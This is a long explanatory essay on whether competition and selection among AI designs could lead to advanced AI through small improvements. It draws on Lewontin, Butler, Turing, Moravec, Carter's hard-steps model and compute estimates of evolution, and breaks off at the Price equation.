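# Whether competition among machine designs can produce advanced AI through small improvements

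## The argument and where it came from

Since the 1860s, some writers have argued that machines evolve. Inventors and firms produce many designs, users prefer some of them, and makers copy those with changes, so machines improve over generations without anyone planning the whole course. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the argument is that this process could lead through many modest improvements to advanced AI, meaning machines that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The usual precedent is natural selection, which produced human intelligence without a designer.

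Broken into premises, the argument runs:

1. Machine designs vary.
2. Makers copy the successful designs, with changes.
3. Competition keeps the better designs and removes the worse ones.
4. A path of small steps leads from present designs to advanced AI, and each step on it is useful enough that somebody would keep it.
5. So competition will reach advanced AI.

Premises 1 to 3 describe competitive selection, a process in which people keep and copy the designs that do better in use, sales or tests, and drop the others. Premise 4 concerns which designs are possible and how they relate to one another. It is the claim that incremental improvement is possible all the way to advanced AI, through successive changes that are each small beside the total gain and each build on the last. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on two assumptions that people seldom state, that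 competition goes on for long enough and that the new variants include the next useful step often enough.

This argument covers two quite different views. The stronger one holds that selection among variants is enough to produce advanced AI, even if nobody understands how it works. This view needs strict versions of all four premises. Copies must closely resemble their originals, or the gains would be lost between generations. Every intermediate design must work well enough to be selected, since nobody is planning ahead. And each next step must be close enough to reach through changes made without understanding.

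The weak claim is that competition directs and speeds deliberate engineering, which reaches advanced AI in small steps. It allows looser versions of premises 2 and 4. An engineer can take an idea from a product that failed, or spend three years on a design that loses money because she expects its successor to be profitable. But unlike the strong claim, the weak claim requires engineers to understand enough to propose good changes. If they run out of ideas, progress stalls however fiercely their employers compete. The weak claim also risks being trivial, because almost everyone agrees that firms compete and that engineers improve things. The substantive questions are how much competition speeds the work and what it directs the work towards. Proof that AI companies are rivals would support the weak claim but do little to support the strong one.

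### Variation, heredity and selection

The first three premises have the same form as a well-known summary of Darwin's theory. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced the theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (selection, or "differential fitness"). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). The population will change while all three conditions hold.

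Lewontin's conditions are general enough to apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, which could include machines. He required a correlation between parent and offspring but no particular mechanism of inheritance, and he allowed that culture could supply the correlation as well as genes. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. But he cautioned that biologists had theorised a great deal about selection on molecules, cells, populations and whole species, with almost no direct experimental or field evidence for it. Likewise, the fact that the theory could apply to machines is not evidence that it describes them.

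One of the exceptions he reported is a test-tube experiment by Spiegelman and his colleagues. They mixed a single molecule of RNA with the raw materials for more RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, some of which were copied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. If they started in equal numbers and materials didn't run short, the variant would outnumber the original by about 1,450 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute. A molecule's fitness therefore depends on its environment, just as a product's would depend on its market.

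Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, described Lewontin's 1970 wording, which requires heritable fitness, as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* discusses Lewontin's 1985 version, which instead requires offspring to inherit traits. A commercial product can pass on its traits without passing on its fitness. Suppose a chatbot wins users because its maker also sells a popular phone. A rival's copy would inherit the chatbot's traits but not its success, so under the 1970 wording this kind of success does not help spread the design.

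Godfrey-Smith's chapter also recommends reading Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement that if the conditions hold, a trait may be expected to evolve. The statement doesn't imply how far the trait will evolve or in what direction. Selection can even keep a population unchanged, as in Lewontin's example of a stable mixture of types at equilibrium, where parents' fitness no longer predicts that of their offspring. Premises 1 to 3 therefore establish that change will occur, but the argument needs premise 4 to establish where that change will lead.

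### Cumulative selection

Selection can build complicated things because it is cumulative, meaning that each round starts from the survivors of the last. Suppose a machine has 20 parts, each with 10 possible settings, only one of which is right. That makes 10^20 possible machines. Drawing complete machines at random instead would take 10^20 draws on average to find the right one, or roughly 3,200 years at a billion draws a second.

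Now suppose each right setting improves the machine a little by itself. A designer starts with every part wrong, gives a random part a random setting, keeps the change if the machine improves, and repeats. Getting every part right takes about 720 trials on average. The strong claim is attractive because nobody needs to know what any part does.

However, the saving depends entirely on premise 4. Suppose the benefit appears only when all g parts in a group are right together. If the 20 parts form n = 20/g groups and each trial resets one whole group at random, the average number of trials is n × 10^g × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

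| Parts that must be right together | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 720 |
| 2 | about 2,900 |
| 5 | about 830,000 |
| 20 | 10^20 |

These figures understate the work blind search would need, because they assume each trial resets exactly the parts that belong together. Even so, going from single parts to groups of five multiplies the work by more than a thousand, and with all 20 parts in one group, cumulative selection has no advantage over the lucky draw. Competition among firms trying settings at random would not reduce the number of trials needed. A thousand firms would get through them a thousand times faster, which would help in the third row but still be far too slow in the fourth.

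Understanding also reduces the number of trials. In the easiest case, someone who works through the parts in order and notes what she has tried needs at most 180 trials, while someone who can see what is wrong with each part needs 20. The weak claim relies on this second kind of saving as well as the first.

### From Butler to Moravec

Samuel Butler, later a novelist, was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. The letter, signed "Cellarius", traces all machinery from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, then the largest steamship. Butler proposed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. His example was the watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth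 century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

Butler concluded that people were daily giving machines more power and more self-regulation, and that self-regulation would become for machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He thought it was "simply a question of time" before humans became to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He recommended destroying every machine immediately.

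It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant this, and the letter contains little evidence for his claims. He admitted that he knew too little of natural history or machinery to trace the lines of descent. But the letter does contain premises 1 to 3 in recognisable form. Butler also separates the lack of an overall plan from a lack of understanding at each step, which the strong claim conflates. In his picture, nobody intends the final result, but people devise the improvements at every stage. He expected the reproduction of machines to stay in human hands, at least until machines had reproductive organs of a kind he could hardly imagine. The letter therefore supports the weak claim better than the strong one.

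Butler says in his preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*. It grew into part of the novel, which was published in 1872. In the novel, a traveller finds a country that has destroyed its machines, and he translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise's fictional author says in the first chapter that no existing machine is dangerous, but fears how fast machines are changing, since no class of beings has ever "made so rapid a movement forward".

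The treatise fills two gaps that the letter had left. One is what replaces the struggle for existence among machines, which cannot fight one another. Butler's answer in *Erewhon* is that people do the struggling for them. Anyone who neglects machinery, or uses inferior machinery, falls behind in "the race of competition" and suffers for it. This is the first clear statement of premise 3 as rivalry among the users of machines. It also explains why the process would be hard to leave, since each person who adopts a better machine is acting sensibly.

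The other gap is heredity. Critics objected that machines have no reproductive system. The treatise replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People could help machines reproduce in the same way. The treatise adds that one should not look for a steam engine's single parent, because the engine is a society of parts, each made by its own specialised machines. The clover comparison is ingenious and shows that reproduction can depend on an outside helper. It fails because engineers, unlike bees, redesign what they help reproduce, often with a reason to think the new version will work better.

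The treatise's last chapter, *The Machines*, comes closest to premise 4. It describes the steam engine's self-oiling devices, governors and buffers as improvements "being selected for perpetuity", and invites the reader to imagine a hundred thousand years of them. It attributes to complacent readers the thought that the change would be too gradual for anyone to feel a shock. Butler then had a second author reply that machines are extra limbs, and that the human beings who wear them are what evolves. This author adds that humans modify themselves with forethought, whereas animals are modified by circumstances. Butler's book thus contains something near the strong claim and a reply that amounts to the weak one. His narrator reports that the first author won the argument and the machines were destroyed.

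In section 7 of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to program a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that it would need about 10^9 binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write that much in fifty years if they never threw anything away. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Since the first child machine would probably be a poor one, the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, try another, and keep the better one. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

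He then gave two reasons to hope that this would be faster than evolution. An intelligent experimenter can measure an advantage sooner than survival of the fittest does. The experimenter also does not have to wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix. In present terms, he was replacing blind variation (changes made without regard to whether they will help) with directed variation (changes proposed because someone expects them to help). He kept some randomness because, when many solutions would work, drawing at random can find one sooner than a systematic search that starts in a region with none.

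So far this is the weak claim, and it involves no market because a single experimenter does all the judging. But Turing also said that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The experimenter understands the search method and some of the causes of failure, but not the mind that results. Much of the later dispute over the two claims comes from overlooking this distinction, because "nobody understands how it works" can refer to the method or to the product. Turing made no great claims for the scheme, and opened the section by saying that he had no very convincing positive arguments.

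In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his proposals about building with molecular machinery, extended the evolutionary account to technology in general. He argued that designs evolve by variation and selection, and that ideas, which he called "memes" after Richard Dawkins, do too. Unlike nature, engineers vary designs on purpose and discard most failures in thought or calculation, before anyone has built them. Companies and countries then compete over the results. Drexler expected this pressure to advance both molecular technology and AI in stages, because each stage would reward whoever reached it. Of the historical texts, this is the plainest case for the weak claim, with competition supplying the motive and direction and engineers supplying the designs.

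The roboticist Hans Moravec focused mainly on premise 4. In *Mind Children* (1988), he presented intelligent robots as humanity's descendants and rapidly growing computer power as the way to build them. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he drew what he called a loose parallel with animals. He wrote that industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, and that the best computer-controlled robots were like the simpler invertebrates. He predicted that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the following decade should allow robots with the senses and movement of a reptile.

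By the end of the 1990s, the parallel with biological evolution had grown into a sequence of robot generations. According to Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the steady growth of computer power suggests a step-by-step route to robot intelligence, similar to the biological one but faster. He would welcome great theories but did not think this route depended on them, since natural intelligence had also arisen in small steps through a chain of workable animals. He described a first generation of general-purpose robots that would have lizard-scale minds and run their programs inflexibly. A second would learn from reward and punishment as mammals do, a third would rehearse tasks in an internal model of the world like a small primate, and a fourth would reason abstractly. Each generation would do enough useful work to sell, and the sales would fund the next.

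Moravec's dates varied somewhat. According to the publisher's summary of *Robot* (1999), machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that robots would only be starting to rival human intelligence by 2050, with computers that carry out 100 trillion instructions a second. Both forecasts shortened Butler's tens of thousands of years to about half a century.

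Moravec comes closer to the strong claim than anyone else here, and he had a reason for it beyond the growth of hardware. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he said AI's founders had made a giant mistake in thinking they could reach full intelligence by copying the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most human competence is unconscious, so nobody could simply write it down, and robots would have to build it up from the bottom in stages, as brains had. Hanson asked him what drove progress. If it was the computing power available to the typical researcher, then giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others would greatly speed progress. That sounds wrong, presumably because the number of people having ideas also matters, and if it does, hardware and sales are not enough by themselves.

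The parallel with animals also has a weakness. Humans descend from a continuous line of workable animals, because every ancestor had to survive and breed. That does not guarantee a continuous line of robots that somebody will buy, or that robots would pass through the same stages as animals in the same order. The schedule also depends on growth in computer power, which was the work of engineers who understood chips very well.

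Butler's treatise-writer feared that machines would succeed humans, while Moravec looked forward to it. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) again treats the succession as a danger, but it discusses AI companies where Butler's writer discussed steam engines.

### Terms for present-day AI

Turing's division between a child program and its education still fits the way engineers build AI. They write a fairly short program that fixes the form of a calculation but leaves open the values of many numbers in it, often many billions. These numbers are the model weights, and a copy of the weights together with the program is a copy of the system. Training sets the weights. The program makes predictions about a batch of examples, measures its error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction.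 It repeats this with further batches, often hundreds of thousands of times or more.

A large language model is a system trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by producing one token after another. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training that starts from existing weights, for instance to make a general model follow instructions or work in a hospital. Engineers usually measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

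Training changes one set of weights by calculation. It does not choose among rivals, so it is not competitive selection, although people sometimes describe it that way. Competitive selection happens outside training, when laboratories decide which training methods to reuse and which trained models to release or withdraw. The engineers know the full training procedure and can read every weight it produces, but in most cases they cannot tell from the weights how the model arrives at an answer. Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be in roughly this position.

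## What biological evolution shows about machine intelligence

Nobody can check premise 4 in advance for machines, but biological evolution is one case in which a path of small steps led to intelligence. Many writers infer from this that selection can produce intelligence, and that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it more efficiently.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution can do this, people can produce human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He allowed that a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban might stop people from using this ability. He supported the second premise by pointing out that evolution began without any intelligence, so people, who have some, ought to be much faster. Moravec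 had made a similar comparison with flight in 1976, noting that birds, bats and insects flew long before people did.

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not how hard it would be to build an aeroplane. The evolutionary argument for AI has the same gap. Its first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence, and its second is that if evolution could do this, people can too. Chalmers considered the objections that evolution may have relied on processes that no machine can copy, on a history too complicated to repeat, or on enormous luck. He replied by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to defend, but the first now includes the claim that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, which is much harder to establish than the fact that people evolved.

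Chalmers also pointed out that the argument does not settle how people will first build AI. They might simulate a brain neuron by neuron, breed programs by variation and selection, or write a learning program and train it. (He doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the whole intelligence by hand.) So even if the argument works, it does not favour the strong claim over the weak one.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. Both assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that most planets with life would produce something like it. In the argument from problem difficulty, workable designs for intelligence are therefore not terribly rare, so engineers will probably find one by some method. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, computers will become fast enough to run a comparable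 selection process, and people will breed intelligent programs without designing them.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is close to the strong claim, although experimenters rather than buyers would do the selecting. The argument from problem difficulty fits the weak claim, but it has to infer "not too hard for engineers" from "non-hard for evolution", and biology cannot justify that inference. The inference also requires some confidence in engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that anyone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

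### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In one, many simple algorithms produce intelligence, a smooth path of improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and intelligent species evolve on most planets with life. In the other, workable algorithms are rare, there is no smooth path, and intelligent species evolve on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Intelligent beings in either world would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet, so we cannot tell which world we are in from the fact that we evolved.

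In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) illustrated this kind of selection effect with an example. Wheat is disappearing from a barn, and mice and rats are equally likely culprits. An investigator sets a trap and catches a mouse. The catch is evidence that mice are to blame only if the trap could also have held a rat, because a trap too small for rats would have caught a mouse first under either theory. Likewise, the first planet we examine for life is bound to have it, because we live there.

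Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist, in rooms 1 to 10, or a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who exist. All of them would be in those rooms if there were ten people, but only 1% would be if there were a thousand, so the probability of ten people rises to 100/101. In the case of evolution, SSA doesn't favor either of Shulman and Bostrom's worlds, because in both of them all evolved observers live on planets where intelligence evolved.

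The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the further assumption that your existence is evidence for theories with more observers. In the coin case, this cancels the shift exactly and makes the odds even again. For evolution, it overwhelmingly favours the world where intelligence evolves easily, because that world contains 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence was not hard.

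That conclusion is suspiciously strong given how little biology it rests on. SIA also implies that if there is any chance the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, it certainly does. Someone who accepts these consequences can regard the selection effect as harmless. Anyone else has to look for evidence that would differ between the two worlds, such as the timing of evolution and the abilities of animals outside our line of descent.

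### Hard steps

Carter noticed that evolution on Earth had taken about 4 billion years and that the Sun would burn steadily for about 10 billion in all. The two processes are largely unrelated, so there is no obvious reason for the figures to be so close. The time evolution typically needs to produce a civilisation might be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, much longer, or about the same. Carter set aside the last as an unlikely coincidence. If the typical time were much shorter, people should have appeared when the Earth was far younger. He concluded that it is probably much longer, that most planets like ours never produce a civilisation, and that the few that do tend to take most of the available time.

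He modelled this as a series of n critical steps, later known as hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet has. If each step has a chance λ per year of happening, the probability that all n have happened by time t is

p(t) = (1 − e^(−λt))^n,

which is close to (λt)^n when λt is small. Now consider only the planets that finish within their habitable lifetime T. The share of them that have finished by time t is about (t/T)^n. The difficulty of the steps, λ, has dropped out. So dates can tell us something about how many hard steps there were, but almost nothing about how hard each of them was.

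The table applies this formula to Carter's figures and to a more recent estimate in which the Earth stays habitable for 5.6 billion years and people appear after 4.6 billion.

| Hard steps | Share of successes as early as ours, 4 of 10 billion years | Share as early as ours, 4.6 of 5.6 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 82% |
| 2 | 16% | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 55% |
| 5 | 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% |
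| 20 | 0.000001% | 2% |

Carter's own figures allowed only one or two hard steps, for which he suggested the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". The shorter habitable period allows more steps, and Carter updated the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

Hanson used locks to explain why information about difficulty is missing. In his example, burglars have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. They open the easy locks in about the usual time, but each hard lock takes them roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours, whether an average attempt would need ten hours or a million years. A fairly steady evolutionary record could therefore include a step of almost any difficulty.

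In this model, if there were only a handful of hard steps, chance cannot have helped our ancestors at hundreds or thousands of separate points, so ordinary selection must have been enough between the hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Both points give premise 4 some support, because they suggest that evolution could cover most of the biological path through small improvements.

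They admit a loophole, though. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to arise might usually be a dead end that prevents better ones from getting started. Intelligence would then be rare even though no step took unusually long, and the dates would look the same. The first design would be a local optimum, meaning that no single small change improves it although better designs exist. Engineers might get stuck in the same way, although they are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again.

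Carter dismissed fast evolution because he found it hard to think of a reason why people should have arrived so late. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply that geologists can easily think of one, because the Earth did not have the conditions people need until late in its history. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen level, and that much has been reliably present for only about the last 9% of the planet's history. Open fires, and therefore industry based on burning fuel, need about 88%. On this account, evolution could have been quick at each stage once conditions allowed it.

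They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. An event can look unique because the first species to manage it filled the available niche and kept others out, or because other attempts died out and left no trace. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent structure for photosynthesis only once. Then they recognised a much more recent case in an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which has only three known photosynthetic species. If these had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

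Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. The candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly, on average 0.84 billion years apart, as the hard-steps model predicts. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. If it was a fluke, the evolution of intelligent life still depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology.

For AI, where luck entered evolution matters more than how much luck there was. Computers don't need a genetic code or oxygen in the atmosphere, so engineers can skip those obstacles even if life on Earth was lucky in its chemistry or had to wait for the air to change. A lucky step in the evolution of brains would be more worrying, because engineers might have to repeat it. Of Carter's two suggestions, only the one about the brain bears directly on premise 4.

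### Crows and octopuses

Other intelligent animals provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our existence guarantees that every necessary step happened at least once in our own ancestry, but not that anything similar happened in other lineages. If several lineages evolved the same ability separately, which is called convergent evolution, the ability was probably not very hard to evolve from their common starting point.

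The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, and its other descendants include earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they deceive thieves to protect their hidden food. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

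So getting from a primitive nervous system to complex learning and tool use probably did not need extraordinary luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gave three possible explanations for this record. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may have been one more hard step between animals like these and humans. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusual brain design that was easy to extend, and we find it in our history because beings like us could not have evolved without it.

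It is hard to rule out that the common ancestor was unusual. Eyes, a standard example of convergent evolution, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. Octopus and human brains could likewise depend on an obscure and very lucky feature of the ancient worm from which both species descend. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so convergence is not evidence about how hard it was to evolve the first one. They think it somewhat plausible that early neurons involved a serious but hidden design problem, though computer models of single neurons have predicted their behaviour quite well.

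The remaining gap between animals and people matters just as much, because no other living species has anything like human technology. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study by Roth and Dicke, who found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. But even if no single ability is unique to humans, the combination may still have been hard to evolve. A second civilisation would settle the question, but the first might well prevent it from appearing. Humans have taken over the niche for clever tool-users and may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, so the lack of rivals is weak evidence either way.

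We also don't know whether a crow's intelligence could develop into human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that don't extend easily to other tasks. A crow is much more versatile than a chess program, but its brain design might still not scale up very far.

Convergence is therefore much better evidence about the middle of the path to human intelligence than about either end. The selection effect could still be hiding a difficult step in the evolution of the first neurons or in the last few million years.

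### How much computation evolution used

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having computers powerful enough to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the size of that search by the computation needed to simulate all the nervous systems that natural selection could have acted on. They left out bacteria, although these vastly outnumber animals, because building a machine that runs on electricity doesn't require reinventing the chemistry of the cell.

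One estimate of the number of neurons alive at any one time assumes about 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, for a total of 10^24. The figure per insect is generous, because most smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Multiplying the total by ten to include birds, mammals, tiny crustaceans and other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than 10^18 neurons altogether.

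They then allowed a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed and amounts to about 3 × 10^16 seconds. Multiplying this by the number of neurons gives 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds. The last step is to estimate the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail matters and is by far the most uncertain part of the estimate.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per neuron per second | FLOP for the whole history |
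|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic, with many compartments per neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to finish the job in a year, a total of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The top of their range matches the table, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than the table's figure for the model that needs the least compute, and the inputs they list do not explain the difference. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at about 10^16 FLOP per second. Ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, and at that rate a supercomputer would have needed another century to reach about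 the bottom of the range.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 report on forecasting AI from "biological anchors", or comparisons with brains and evolution. She put the computation done by all the animals alive at a typical moment at about 10^25 FLOP per second, and the time since the first neurons at about 10^16 seconds. The product, 10^41 FLOP, is her "evolution anchor". It lies within Shulman and Bostrom's range, close to the figure their inputs give for the most abstract model of a neuron.

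These totals probably overstate what engineers would need. Natural selection acted on disease resistance and many other traits besides intelligence, and it often worked against larger brains, which use energy and take time to mature. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. An experimenter could select directly for reasoning, using tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom thought these advantages might reduce the totals by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and saw no good way to narrow the range.

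Carter's paper gives a rough figure for one of these savings. He calculated that an advantage of about 1% per generation could produce major changes within a few thousand generations. On that basis, evolution took many tens of thousands of times longer to produce people than it would have under strong selection steadily directed towards them. But his calculation depends on premise 4, that useful variants are always available to select.

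Other considerations increase the amount of computing needed. The estimate covers brains but not bodies or surroundings, and simulating a detailed world could take far more computing than simulating the animals in it. Shulman and Bostrom reasonably doubt that breeding intelligence would require a close copy of nature. The more serious problem is that the estimate covers only one planet. If Earth was one lucky success among a vast number of failures, a reliable method would need enough computing to cover the failures too.

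### What present AI systems add

The largest training runs use far less computation than any of these estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times larger, and even the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range is about 600 billion times larger. Newer runs may well exceed Grok 4's, but the anchor would still be about two trillion times larger than a run with a hundred times Grok 4's computation.

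The evolutionary totals include all the failures, whereas the figure for Grok 4 covers a single run and leaves out the earlier models and abandoned experiments from which engineers learned how to build it, so the two are not quite comparable. Including that earlier work would still leave a large gap, since a million runs of Grok 4's size would use 5 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's figure.

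Today's language models can write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems. Engineers got this far with far less computation than evolution used, and it would be a mistake to assume that further progress requires that much. This supports the argument from problem difficulty, which needed some independent reason to trust engineers. It gives much less support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because the savings came largely from directed search. Developers trained these models rather than evolving them from simple beginnings by blind mutation and selection.

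The models also had a head start over evolution because they learned from an enormous amount of text written by people, who already had evolved brains and thousands of years of accumulated culture. The FLOP count for a training run excludes the work of producing that text. If the evolution of human intelligence did depend on a very unlikely step, people have since written down much of what resulted, and a machine can learn from that writing without repeating the step. The success of language models is therefore compatible with both of Shulman and Bostrom's worlds, including the one in which human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

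## Whether AI designs vary, inherit and compete

Checking premises 1 to 3 for AI first requires deciding what counts as a design. A company that releases a new chatbot may have reused an older model's weights, its training method, its written instructions or only its name, and the chatbot has a different ancestry in each case. Biologists use the term "unit of selection" for the thing that selection keeps or drops. The main candidates in AI are weights, architectures and training methods, system prompts, products and firms.

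### What makers copy

Weights are the simplest case, because copying them means copying a file, and software can check that every digit matches. Even DNA copying is slightly less exact. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) reports that cells that proofread and repair their DNA generally make at most one error per 10 billion letters in a generation, and that evolution needs some errors to supply variation. Accidental errors in copied weights are too rare to supply enough variation, so developers have to introduce it themselves.

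They usually do so by fine-tuning, which produces a new model with one clear parent. Developers also train adapters, small sets of extra weights that work alongside the originals, and quantize models, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Some merge models by combining their weights, which produces a model with several parents.

A copy of a fine-tuned model includes every change that fine-tuning made to the original, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at work. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) call the inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals evolved this way.

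Training methods and architectures (the forms of calculation that the weights fill in) spread more loosely. An engineer reads a paper or code and adapts it, perhaps taking a data-filtering method from one laboratory and a network layout from another. It would be hard to identify one parent for a method with twenty sources. Methods and weights can also have separate histories. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, so it can behave like the older model without sharing its weights or architecture.

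A system prompt is text that a company places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anyone who has the text can copy it exactly, and editing it takes almost no effort. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* describes an experiment that evolved prompts while the model's weights stayed fixed. The prompts were instructions for a language model on how to score people's answers to a psychological test. The same model altered and combined the prompts, and the researchers kept those that predicted best, stopping once ten generations in a row had brought less than 1% improvement. This fits Lewontin's conditions about as well as anything in AI, although the changes were proposed by a program that understands English. But a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with its successor, so an exact copy can inherit the prompt's traits without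 its fitness.

Customers choose among products, each of which combines a model with a prompt, tools, an interface and a price. A new version of a product usually resembles both its predecessor and the rivals from which its maker borrowed features. Firms are the least like organisms, because they grow, shrink or fail but rarely have offspring. The closest they come to reproducing is when employees leave to start a new company, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses a simulation to argue that selection can work on things that persist without reproducing, if they change their surroundings in ways that help them last. A firm might do this by getting thousands of programmers to build on its tools, though the simulated units are abstract and weren't designed to represent firms.

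Observers who choose different units would describe the same event differently. Suppose a company retires the model behind its chatbot and trains a replacement from scratch, using an improved version of the old method. The company also edits the prompt slightly, keeps the product's name and gains users.

| Unit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weights | One line ended and another began without a parent |
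| Training method | The old method had a modified descendant |
| System prompt | A near-exact copy moved to a new environment |
| Product | A new version replaced the old one and did better |
| Firm | The same firm grew and had no offspring |

When companies train their largest models from scratch, as they often do, improvements pass from one generation to the next mainly through methods and data, which have the most tangled ancestry. The strongest evidence for heredity in AI concerns weights, which developers can copy almost perfectly but which may carry only part of the long-run progress.

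### Separating selection from copying

Suppose that the average model gets better from one year to the next. Developers may have dropped the worse models, or they may have improved each model as they copied it. An equation published by George Price in 1970 separates the two effects:

mean(w) × change in mean(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × change in z)

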